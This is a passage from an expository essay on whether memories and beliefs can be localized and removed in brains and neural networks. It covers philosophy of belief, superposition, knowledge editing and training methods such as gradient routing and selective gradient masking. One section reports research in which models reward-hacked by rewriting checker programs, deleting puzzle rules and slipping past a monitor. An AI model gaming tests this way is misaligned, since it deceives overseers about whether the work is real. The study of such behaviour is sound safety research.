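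Reactivating these cells is enough to set off the memory, but they may not contain all of it, because a small group of cells could work like an index that calls up activity elsewhere. Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009), in *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory*, tested removal more directly. They raised the level of a protein in some cells of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, which made those cells more likely to take part in the next memory. After the mice had learned to fear a tone, the researchers killed those cells, and the mice lost their fear of it. Killing a similar number of random cells in the same region did not remove the fear.

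Mass action can't explain that difference, because the amount of damage was the same. However, the researchers had influenced in advance which cells would hold the memory, which makes it easier to find than one that formed naturally.

A memory that seems lost may also survive. In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) trained mice by shocking them in a box, then gave them a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. The mice no longer showed fear in the box, but they froze when the researchers activated the labelled cells with light. In the terms used for networks, the drug had suppressed the memory without removing it.

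Engram experiments contradict the idea that all tissue in an area holds every memory equally, but they are compatible with distributed storage, because the labelled cells lie scattered among others and one cell can take part in several memories. For some simple habits, the scattering is limited. In rabbits trained to blink at a tone, David McCormick, Richard Thompson and others found that the response depends on one small nucleus in the cerebellum. The trained blink disappears while a drug silences the nucleus and returns when the drug wears off.

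Labelling identifies cells by their activity, which corresponds to activations in an artificial network. Most researchers think lasting memory depends instead on the connections between cells, which correspond to weights. This is an important gap in the comparison, and philosophers had emphasized the same difference years earlier.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

The best-known argument that a network's weights contain no separate beliefs comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They start with what ordinary people assume about the mind. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Nobody finds this story incoherent, so Ramsey and colleagues conclude that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain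 or lose one at a time. It also treats them as semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content that can be stated in a sentence, and as causes of other beliefs and of behaviour. They call these three assumptions propositional modularity.

The causal part assumes that there is a fact about which beliefs a person used to reach a conclusion. In another of their examples, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. Common sense allows that he may have used only the belief about the train, only the belief about the hotel, or both.

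Older computer models of memory fit these assumptions. In one common design, every proposition is a labelled node linked to the concepts it involves, so a programmer can delete one node without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, to show the contrast. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its 73 adjustable numbers are 68 weights and five biases, which the hidden and output units add to their inputs.

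The input for "Dogs have fur" was a string of eight digits for dogs followed by eight for having fur. The researchers trained the network on 16 propositions, ten of them true, such as "Fish have gills", and six false, such as "Cats have fins". They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network had learned more than a list, because it also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16.

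They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. In a model with labelled nodes, the extra belief would be one extra node. Every answer in Network A uses many weights and all four hidden units, and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the weights is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer.

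They argued that if human memory works like Network A, then nothing in the head matches what common sense calls a belief. In that case we should conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way. Their argument applies only to networks whose storage is widely distributed, whose hidden units stand for nothing in particular, and which are meant as theories of thinking itself, not of the hardware underneath.

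The comparison between A and B is too weak to support the argument. Two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different starting weights would also end up with different weights throughout, even though neither had learned anything extra. To find out whether "Dogs have fur" can be removed from Network A, someone would have to edit that network.

### Where else a belief might be

One reply is that the separate items exist but are hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that a listing of those addresses would look like a jumble. Someone who understood the system could still erase one sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out such a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to their critics to show that one was likely.

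Rank-one editing partly meets that demand. The Eiffel Tower edit changes a whole grid of weights in one pattern, and the model mostly keeps its knowledge of other landmarks, which is close to erasing a scattered sentence. But edits to GPT-2 XL also changed some answers about similar subjects, which shouldn't happen if the code is fully discrete.

Other critics looked for beliefs in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the values of its four hidden units mark a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so the points could be the separate items that nobody can find in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today. They added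 that a person has a great many beliefs at once, while a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

In a refined version of the proposal, the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. The network has this disposition even when the pattern is absent, just as a dry sugar cube is still disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last but denied that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions, so nobody can say that one disposition helped cause an answer and another did not.

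The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to say that a particular belief caused an action without finding a separate part for that belief. A belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. A man who sees a car crash would not have dialled 999 if he had not believed there was a crash, but he would still have dialled it if he had not believed that cats have fur. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the Clouseau example. If the inspector drew his conclusion from his belief about the train, he might still have reached it without that belief by remembering that the hotel was closed. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief played no part.

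Clark's test is in effect a deletion experiment, and people can run it on a network. Stich's objection then matters in practice, because a model that still gives the old answer after an edit may have kept the target or may have worked the answer out from something else. Stich also lost confidence in the larger argument. In the same reply, he came to suspect that the claim that beliefs don't exist is neither true nor false, because no theory settles how wrong common sense must be about beliefs before the word "belief" refers to nothing.

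### Superposition

Research on language models has since strengthened both the holists' case and that of the critics who looked to the activations. Ramsey and colleagues were right that a layer has only one pattern of activations for a given token, but that pattern can be a sum of several features, each with its own direction, so it can carry many items at once.

If all the features are at right angles to one another, a network can have no more features than dimensions. In superposition, a network fits in more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only two features when several were usually active together, but kept all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon, when features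 were rarely active.

This arrangement causes interference between features. Suppose the five directions are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, and the network reads each feature by measuring how far the activation extends along its direction. If only A is active, with a strength of 1, the reading for A is 1. Its neighbours B and E read 0.31, and C and D read −0.81. The network treats negative readings as zero, and a threshold of 0.31 removes the false readings for B and E, leaving only A. If A and C are both active at that strength, each reads only 0.19, while B, which is inactive, reads 0.62. The network then detects B and misses both A and C.

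Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features rarely occur together, as in text, where a passage about tax law rarely mentions coral reefs. It also works better in spaces with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, which is typical of a mid-sized language model, two random directions overlap by only about 0.016.

This explains why a network can look holistic to someone who inspects it one neuron at a time. Each neuron contributes to many features, so its activity has no single clear meaning, although each feature still has its own direction. In the pentagon, removing A's direction leaves one dimension, in which B and C point the same way and differ only in strength. In a large model, removing one feature's direction would weaken a typical feature very little. It would most weaken the features closest to the deleted one, and features for related things often lie close together.

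A feature in the activations is temporary, and the weights have to produce it whenever the right input arrives. The same weights can produce many features, which is why Clark called the storage in networks like A "superpositional". An editor who finds a clean direction for an item has found where it appears, but may still have to change weights that serve other items to stop it from appearing.

### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

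Even a network with perfectly separate storage could resist the removal of one belief, if holism of content is right. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the classic source, that experience never tests a belief alone. Suppose someone believes that a train leaves at nine, finds the platform empty at ten to nine, and still sees no train by half past. She can give up her belief about the timetable, or she can decide that her watch is wrong or that it is Sunday. Quine compared our beliefs to a fabric, or in a later book a web, that touches experience only at its edges. In his view, a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and no belief is safe from revision.

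On this view, logic doesn't determine what else should change when one belief is deleted. Suppose an editor removes a system's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The system may still believe that the tower stands near the Seine and that Parisians complained about the view when it went up, and it can infer the deleted belief from these. The editor can delete these supporting beliefs too, but they have support of their own, and there is no clear place to stop. If the editor leaves them, the system is either inconsistent or likely to recover what it lost. Researchers have tested language models for this by asking them about linked beliefs after an edit.

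Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a belief gets its subject matter from its place in a pattern of other beliefs. To wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person must believe that guns are weapons, that a gun is a lasting physical object, and much else, though Davidson added that there is no fixed list of required beliefs. He had already made a broader point in "Mental Events" (1970), that we can make sense of what someone believes only together with her other attitudes, including what she wants, intends, hopes and fears.

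If no particular belief about guns is required, then after one is removed, the others would still be about guns. But a model that had lost everything about guns except the sentence "The gun is loaded" might go on producing that sentence, and on Davidson's view it would not believe anything about a gun. His holism limits how much an editor can remove from one subject before what remains changes its meaning, but it is only a weak objection to small deletions.

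Davidson's view implies more for attitudes. If a model's apologies count as apologies partly because it wishes to please its users, removing that wish also changes what the apologies express, even if their wording stays the same. Whether language models have attitudes in Davidson's sense is disputed. His point about meaning doesn't depend on how weights are arranged, so better editing techniques wouldn't answer it.

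A more extreme holism would make the content of each belief depend on every other belief. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism* (1992), objected that holists had not shown why a belief that depends on some others must depend on all of them. The extreme view also has the odd implications that two people who disagree about anything share no beliefs, and that learning the price of milk alters one's belief that the earth is round. Ramsey and colleagues, who argued for holism of storage, granted that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about keys and refrigerators. They still held that Henry, who has this background, can forget only that the keys are there.

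### From shared storage to total replacement

The claim that a deep fault can be cured only by replacing the system usually rests on an argument about how networks store what they learn. According to this argument, every weight takes part in everything the network has learned, so any change to the weights changes everything, and no item can be removed without the rest. Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of such networks, gave the argument some support in a remark that Ramsey and colleagues quote. He warned that when such a network fails to meet its goals, one can't in general trace the failure to any particular state or part of a state.

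Both steps of the argument are faulty. An editor can change a weight that serves many items without altering all of them, by also changing other weights so that the effects cancel, as in the two-weight network described earlier. Network A has more room for this than that network did, with 73 adjustable numbers and only 16 trained answers. Some small, coordinated change will usually move one answer and, to a first approximation, leave the other 15 unchanged. That calculation covers only the trained answers, so the edit may still change others, such as the one about cats' legs.

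The second step treats any loss as total loss. Lashley, whom holists like to cite, found evidence against this. Rats that lost less than a tenth of their cortex made about 50% more errors than intact rats when learning the fifth maze, but they did learn it, and the impairment grew smoothly with the size of the wound. Rats could also lose the light-and-dark habit while keeping the ability to learn it, which contradicts Flourens's claim that all faculties are lost and recovered together. Damage to the cortex did not affect how well rats learned to open a box by pressing two platforms.

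Mass action implies that cutting out tissue is a bad way to remove one memory, because a cut large enough to destroy it would weaken much else by a similar amount. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network is setting a large share of the weights to zero, and if storage is holistic, there is good reason to expect this to fail. The argument is much weaker against small changes across many weights, which Lashley could not make in a brain.

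Damage from many small changes can still add up, as it did with AlphaEdit. Holism of storage predicts this gradual loss, which is hard to explain if memories are entries in a table. A single false fact and an attitude that shows in every conversation may therefore need very different treatment.

Holism of content gives even less support for replacement. Quine thought that when experience forces people to revise their beliefs, they tend to disturb the system as little as they can. His example was a belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, which a person could give up along with a few related beliefs about the street. A replacement would also have its own web of beliefs. If developers trained it on the same texts, it would probably learn the same fault, and to prevent that they would have to know which texts had taught the fault.

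## The view that separability is a matter of degree and can be trained in

The harm an edit does depends on the degree to which its target overlaps with everything else. For example, a network with two weights, w = (1, 0.5), again multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. Question a has the key (1, 0) and question b has the key (0.6, 0.8), so the network answers 1 to both.

Suppose an editor wants to change the network's answer to question a to 0. The smallest edit that does this subtracts 1 from the first weight, leaving (0, 0.5), but it also lowers the answer to b from 1 to 0.4. To keep the answer to b unchanged, the editor can move the weights only at right angles to b's key. This gives weights of (0, 1.25), so the answer to a is 0 and the answer to b is still 1. But suppose the network also answers a question c, with the key (−0.6, 0.8), which the editor didn't know about.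 The second edit changes the answer to c from −0.2 to 1.

All three keys have length 1, so the product of two keys measures their overlap. After the smallest edit that silences a, the answer to any other question k changes by

−(old answer to a) × (a · k)

The overlap of a and b is 0.6, so the answer to b drops by 0.6. A question whose key is (0, 1), at right angles to a, keeps its answer of 0.5. A question is harder to protect when its key is closer to the target's. The edit that leaves the answer to b unchanged has a length of 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25, compared with 1 for the smallest edit. If the overlap were 0.99, the length would be about 7, and the edit could change unprotected answers much more.

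With two weights, the damage to c was unavoidable. Its key equals b's key minus 1.2 times a's key, so any edit that gives 0 for a and 1 for b must give 1 for c. If there had been a third weight, and c's key had a component along it, an editor who knew about c could also have kept its answer. Clean removal therefore requires spare capacity in the network and knowledge of what must be kept. On the third view, developers can provide some of both during training by reserving part of the network for the target and teaching the rest to work without it.

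### Why ordinary training tends to entangle

According to *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), ordinary training doesn't keep memories separate even when the network has room to. The paper considers a passage that a model reads many times and memorizes. The network could store it using features that only this passage has, and removing it would then harm nothing else, as with the key (0, 1) above. Or it could store the passage by slightly shifting many features that it also uses for other text.

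Their argument relies on a known tendency of gradient descent. In certain simple networks, when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, training ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Spreading a memory across several weights keeps that sum small. Suppose memorizing the passage means raising one output by 1. A single weight on a feature unique to the passage would have to grow from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to the sum. Four weights on shared features, all starting near 0, could grow by 0.25 each, which adds only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Ghosal and colleagues use this idea to prove that training a two-layer network does not lead to the solution that stores the passage separately.

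The proof covers a network whose layers only multiply and add, trained on squared error from a special starting point, and it assumes that the weights behind general skill are small. It rules out only complete separation, so it doesn't show how entangled a real memory is.

Their experiments are more informative on that point. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories shown once and 100 others shown 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched those neurons off. The gentler method, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to an output, worked very well on the random strings but much less well on the ordinary stories. The other method worked poorly on both, and damaged the model more when the target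 was an ordinary story.

A random string resembles nothing else in the training data, whereas an ordinary story shares its words and grammar with other stories. The text people ask to have deleted, such as a songwriter's lyrics or a news article, is more like the story and so is harder to remove. Success at removing artificial strings, which researchers often use to study memorization, may therefore be weak evidence that natural text can be removed.

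### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues tried a remedy that failed in two ways: they reserved some neurons for the repeated text and let only those neurons learn from it. The general neurons therefore learned nothing about language from the repeated stories, which made the model worse than an ordinary one even before the reserved neurons were switched off. Switching them off made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on.

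They trace the second failure to co-adaptation. The reserved neurons are active while the general neurons learn, so the general neurons adjust to their presence. If the reserved neurons add 0.3 to some output, the general neurons learn to produce a value 0.3 too low, and that value stays too low after the reserved neurons are removed. Confining a memory to known neurons is therefore not enough to make it removable.

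The proposed solution is to use memorization sinks. In each feed-forward block, 70% of the neurons are shared, meaning they are always active and learn from every text. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each text has an identifying number that switches on the same 30% of the pool whenever the model reads that text and leaves the rest off. Between two readings of a passage, other texts partly overwrite its exact wording in the shared neurons but strengthen patterns common to many texts. The passage's sinks are off most of the time, so they retain the wording. Once they can reproduce it, the loss on the passage is low, and further readings change the shared neurons very little. The frequent switching also stops the shared neurons from adapting to any particular sink.

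After training, the researchers switched off all the sinks. The model did about as well on new stories as a normally trained model, and its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorized them. They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly from a general text collection. In both, switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap between repeated and new stories.

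The remaining half or so matters if the purpose is to delete a private address. The shared neurons evidently still held part of the wording, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a determined user could extract it. The method also requires someone to recognize repetitions of a text and give them the same number. It still worked with errors in up to 10% of the repetitions, but isolated the memories less well when half the numbers were wrong.

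### Gradient routing

The attempt that failed was modelled on the method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). *Gradient Routing* gives each training example a mask, which multiplies the corrections as they pass back through chosen parts of the network. A value of 1 lets a correction through and 0 blocks it. The network still makes its prediction in the usual way, so the mask affects only which parts learn from the example.

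One of their demonstrations used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images from those numbers. During training, the researchers sent the corrections from digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and those from digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct digits 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

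In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the training corrections for the word "California" to a single entry of each token's vector in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the corrections for those words had not been routed. They call this effect absorption. Once labelled examples have established a place for a topic, what the model learns from related unlabelled examples tends to collect there too.

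Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to data filtering, which leaves the unwanted texts out of training. Filtering removes only the texts that someone has identified, and the model learns normally from any that were missed. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on a small model trained on children's stories, targeting any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added neurons to some layers and routed the corrections from target stories to them. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the damage with a few more training steps on the stories to be kept. When only some of the target stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did. They also applied routing to a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

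### Selective gradient masking, step by step

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer chooses the target and reserves a small part of every layer for it. In the larger experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The developer also sorts the training texts into three groups, which the training program treats differently.

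| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target (forget) | Active | Reserved only |
| Labelled as safe (retain) | Set to zero | General only |
| Unlabelled | Active | Both |

For a forget example, the program calculates the correction for every weight as usual, then sets the corrections for the general weights to zero before updating any weights. Gradient routing blocked corrections earlier, as they passed back through the network, which also altered the corrections for weights that were supposed to learn. Gradient routing still let some target material reach weights that stayed in the model.

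The retain examples address co-adaptation, because the reserved weights are off for these texts and the general weights have to learn to predict without them. The model trains normally on unlabelled texts, which make up most of the training data. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Because the method fixes in advance where the target should be, other researchers have also used it to study entanglement under controlled conditions.

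### Removing Spanish

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. When 20% were unlabelled, the model trained in the ordinary way on 144 million Spanish tokens. After the final zeroing, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled stories had therefore leaked into the general weights, whereas with filtering, by definition, all of it would have.

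Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled. This is encouraging, but an eightfold size range among very small models is weak evidence about how large ones would behave.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that localization reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights are good at Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly activates and corrects those weights. To check this, they fed the trained model test stories with no masking and measured how large a correction each group of weights would get relative to its size. Spanish stories produced larger corrections in the reserved weights, and English stories produced larger ones in the general weights. But the general weights received corrections of similar size from both languages, which doesn't fit well with such low leakage. They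 suspect that the direction of the corrections also matters.

English and Spanish share few words, so they should be easy to separate. Biology is harder to separate from other subjects, because its vocabulary and facts appear throughout medicine, chemistry and geography.

### Removing biology

For the biology experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had assigned each article to one topic, and biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens. The labels were realistically imperfect, since many articles filed under other topics also contain biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter).

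They expressed each result as a share of the computing used in an ordinary training run. A loss of 38%, for example, means an ordinary run would have matched the model with 38% less computing. The last column gives the results of a relearning test, in which they trained each finished model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model.

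| Method | Biology lost | Neighbouring fields lost | General knowledge lost | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% (a gain) | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% (a gain) | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a standard method for models that have already been trained. It trains the model a little further to scramble its activations on the forget set. The knowledge came back after 13 million tokens of further training, about a seventh of what SGTM needed. To catch up, the SGTM model had to be trained on about two-thirds as much biology again as the classifier found in all of Wikipedia, which was roughly 137 million tokens. This is strong evidence that SGTM had removed the knowledge and not just suppressed it.

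The SGTM model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge as the SGTM model. The SGTM model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but its knowledge of biology improved faster at first, so some of that knowledge was probably easier to recover.

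The loss of general knowledge was small. Measured in computing, Shilov and colleagues put it at 5% in their detailed analysis and 6% elsewhere. The filtered models gained because the saved computing was used to train them on more general text. The loss in neighbouring fields is harder to dismiss. Some of it is intended, since medical articles contain biology that should be removed, but a hospital that wanted a model without dangerous biology would also get one noticeably worse at medicine.

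Even before the final zeroing, the SGTM model was poor at biology, with a loss of 85%, which complicates the idea that the knowledge sat in a removable compartment. Strict masking had prevented most of the learning, so the reserved weights held relatively little to remove. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let target texts also train part of each feed-forward block and the table that represents tokens, the loss was 30% before zeroing and 88% after. A developer who wants both a full version and a safe one has to accept less complete removal.

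SGTM thus supports the claim that training can increase separability, within limits. The models were tiny by current standards, and prediction loss is only a proxy for what a model can do. The method requires developers to choose the target before training, whereas most complaints about a model arise after people have used it. The targets, Spanish and biology, were bodies of knowledge, so the experiments don't show whether an attitude can be confined the same way. Work published in 2026 has begun to test each of these limits.

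### Larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added several small modules to each feed-forward block, one for each sensitive field, and left the main block active for all text. Text on virology always trained the virology module, but only sometimes trained the rest of the network. After training, developers can switch each module on or off, so a single model with four modules can serve 16 combinations of knowledge.

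In models with 800 million parameters, the fields removed were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off modules gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data. When the researchers labelled only half of the texts, the modular model did as well on the removed fields as an ordinary run stopped after 60% of its training, while the filtered model did as well as one stopped after 85%. The 60% is high partly because predicting a virology paper takes a lot of ordinary English, which the model was supposed to keep.

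As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed fields fell further below the ordinary model's, and the modular models stayed close to the filtered ones. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the relearning test used about half a million tokens per field, far fewer than Shilov and colleagues used.

Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler design without masking. They trained a model on the general texts alone, froze its weights, and added a small set of extra weights for each field. With complete labels, this worked about as well. In that case, giving the sensitive knowledge its own weights from the start seems to matter most. Routing is worth the added complexity when labels are missing or when a user needs several fields at once. Neither design solves the problem of overlapping content, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be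 able to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap substantially.

### Models that have already been trained

Naming the target before training may be less necessary than it seemed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Each layer of these models has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

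The REX method first finds the experts that the model uses more for hazardous texts than for general ones. It copies them into new, removable experts and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts, while training on general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send hazardous material, and nothing else, to the new experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

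On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, deletion lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of standard material. The hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%, with the best of nine older unlearning methods.

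The final comparison is less decisive than it appears from the figures. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this fine-tuning so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that returns, then deletes them again. Someone who downloads the released model has no such experts, and might recover the knowledge faster. The word "relocation" also overstates what happens. Hazardous knowledge in the old experts fades because training no longer maintains it, and the procedure includes a round of RMU because some of it remains. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that only a developer who starts from scratch can achieve separation.

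### A disposition in removable weights

The first sizeable test on a disposition concerns cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor can catch some of the cheating, but penalizing what it catches may teach the model to cheat in other ways.

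Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from each attempt, without changing the attempt's score. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one of them removable. Attempts that the monitor flags train only the removable set, and all others train both. The researchers also train the model on a separate task with the removable set switched off.

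They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and the program that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but learned to delete the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, it cheated freely during training, but once the researchers removed the extra neurons, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. The share of puzzles it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

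The undetectable tricks never developed in this experiment, so the result can't be credited to absorption. The model was already getting full marks with the trick that the monitor could see, so it had little to gain from the others. In some of the group's smaller experiments, undetectable cheating occurred throughout training and still largely disappeared after removal. But Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests they didn't find the clear split in corrections that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

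A second experiment trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding work by other models, half of which contained cheating, with only a fifth of those records labelled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of them, and a model trained the same way but without routing cheated on about 80%. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated too rarely for the experiment to distinguish the methods, and each method had only one training run. Refusing to cheat on request also means ignoring an instruction, which Ward and colleagues note may be unwelcome in practice.

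Cheating on tests is a narrower disposition than dishonesty or a taste for flattery, and a program can often recognize it. Routing also failed in some settings, sometimes because the model came to produce only cheating, so honest behaviour was never trained. Ward and colleagues add that cheating can survive if what the removable neurons learn from flagged attempts doesn't carry over to kinds of cheating the monitor misses. A developer who wanted to confine flattery this way would need a monitor that recognizes at least some flattery while the model is learning it.

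## Does knowing where a memory sits help to remove it?

A developer who has trained a model with selective gradient masking knows which weights to set to zero. With almost any other model, someone has to find the memory first. The inventors of ROME used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. In 2023, other researchers tested individual facts and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and how well editing there worked.

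### Editing one layer when tracing points to another

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits also worked best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether this match holds for individual facts. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each through the model's 28 layers. Many seemed to sit outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

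The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn, and compared two numbers. The first is the indirect effect from causal tracing, expressed as a share of the probability lost to noise. The second, edit success, is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves for the false answer:

edit success = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, has a success of 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

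If edits work best where a fact is stored, edit success should rise with the strength of the tracing result. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

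These figures somewhat overstate the case against tracing. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other kinds of edit, where the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It was no more useful for erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Tracing helped most, by about 3 points, on an artificial task that copied its own conditions, in which the editor trained the model to answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name.

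### How an edit can override a memory elsewhere

The researchers suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers add, since all layers add to the same vector. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 units in the direction of Paris whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. An editor could change layer 6 to add −3 units in the direction of Paris and 3 in the direction of Rome. The sum then points towards Rome, although layer 17 still adds 3 units towards Paris.

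Real layers interact more than this. Layer 17's input includes layer 6's output, so editing layer 6 might also stop layer 17 from retrieving Paris. The researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis. They find it puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

Tracing may still correctly identify where the network carries a fact while it processes a sentence, but an editor needs to know where a change will alter the answer. The study also judged every edit, including the erasures, by the probabilities of answers, and by that measure the edit to layer 6 succeeded completely.

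### Unlearning in randomly chosen weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, studied removing facts rather than replacing them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their forget set was a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used three existing localization methods, each of which selected the 10% of value rows in the feed-forward blocks that seemed most relevant to the forget set. They then trained each model to forget that set by updating only the selected rows, and compared the results with updating a random 10%.

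Most methods cause more forgetting as they do more damage, so a comparison at a single stopping point can favour either random rows or rows selected using the methods. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in many proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off. On Llama, the area was 0.529 for random rows and between 0.491 and 0.525 for selected rows. On OLMo, it was 0.582 for random rows and at most 0.542 for selected rows.

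The methods might simply have chosen badly. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained the ideal model, on the retain set only.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value rows and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by changing the rows that had learned it and once by changing a different 10%.

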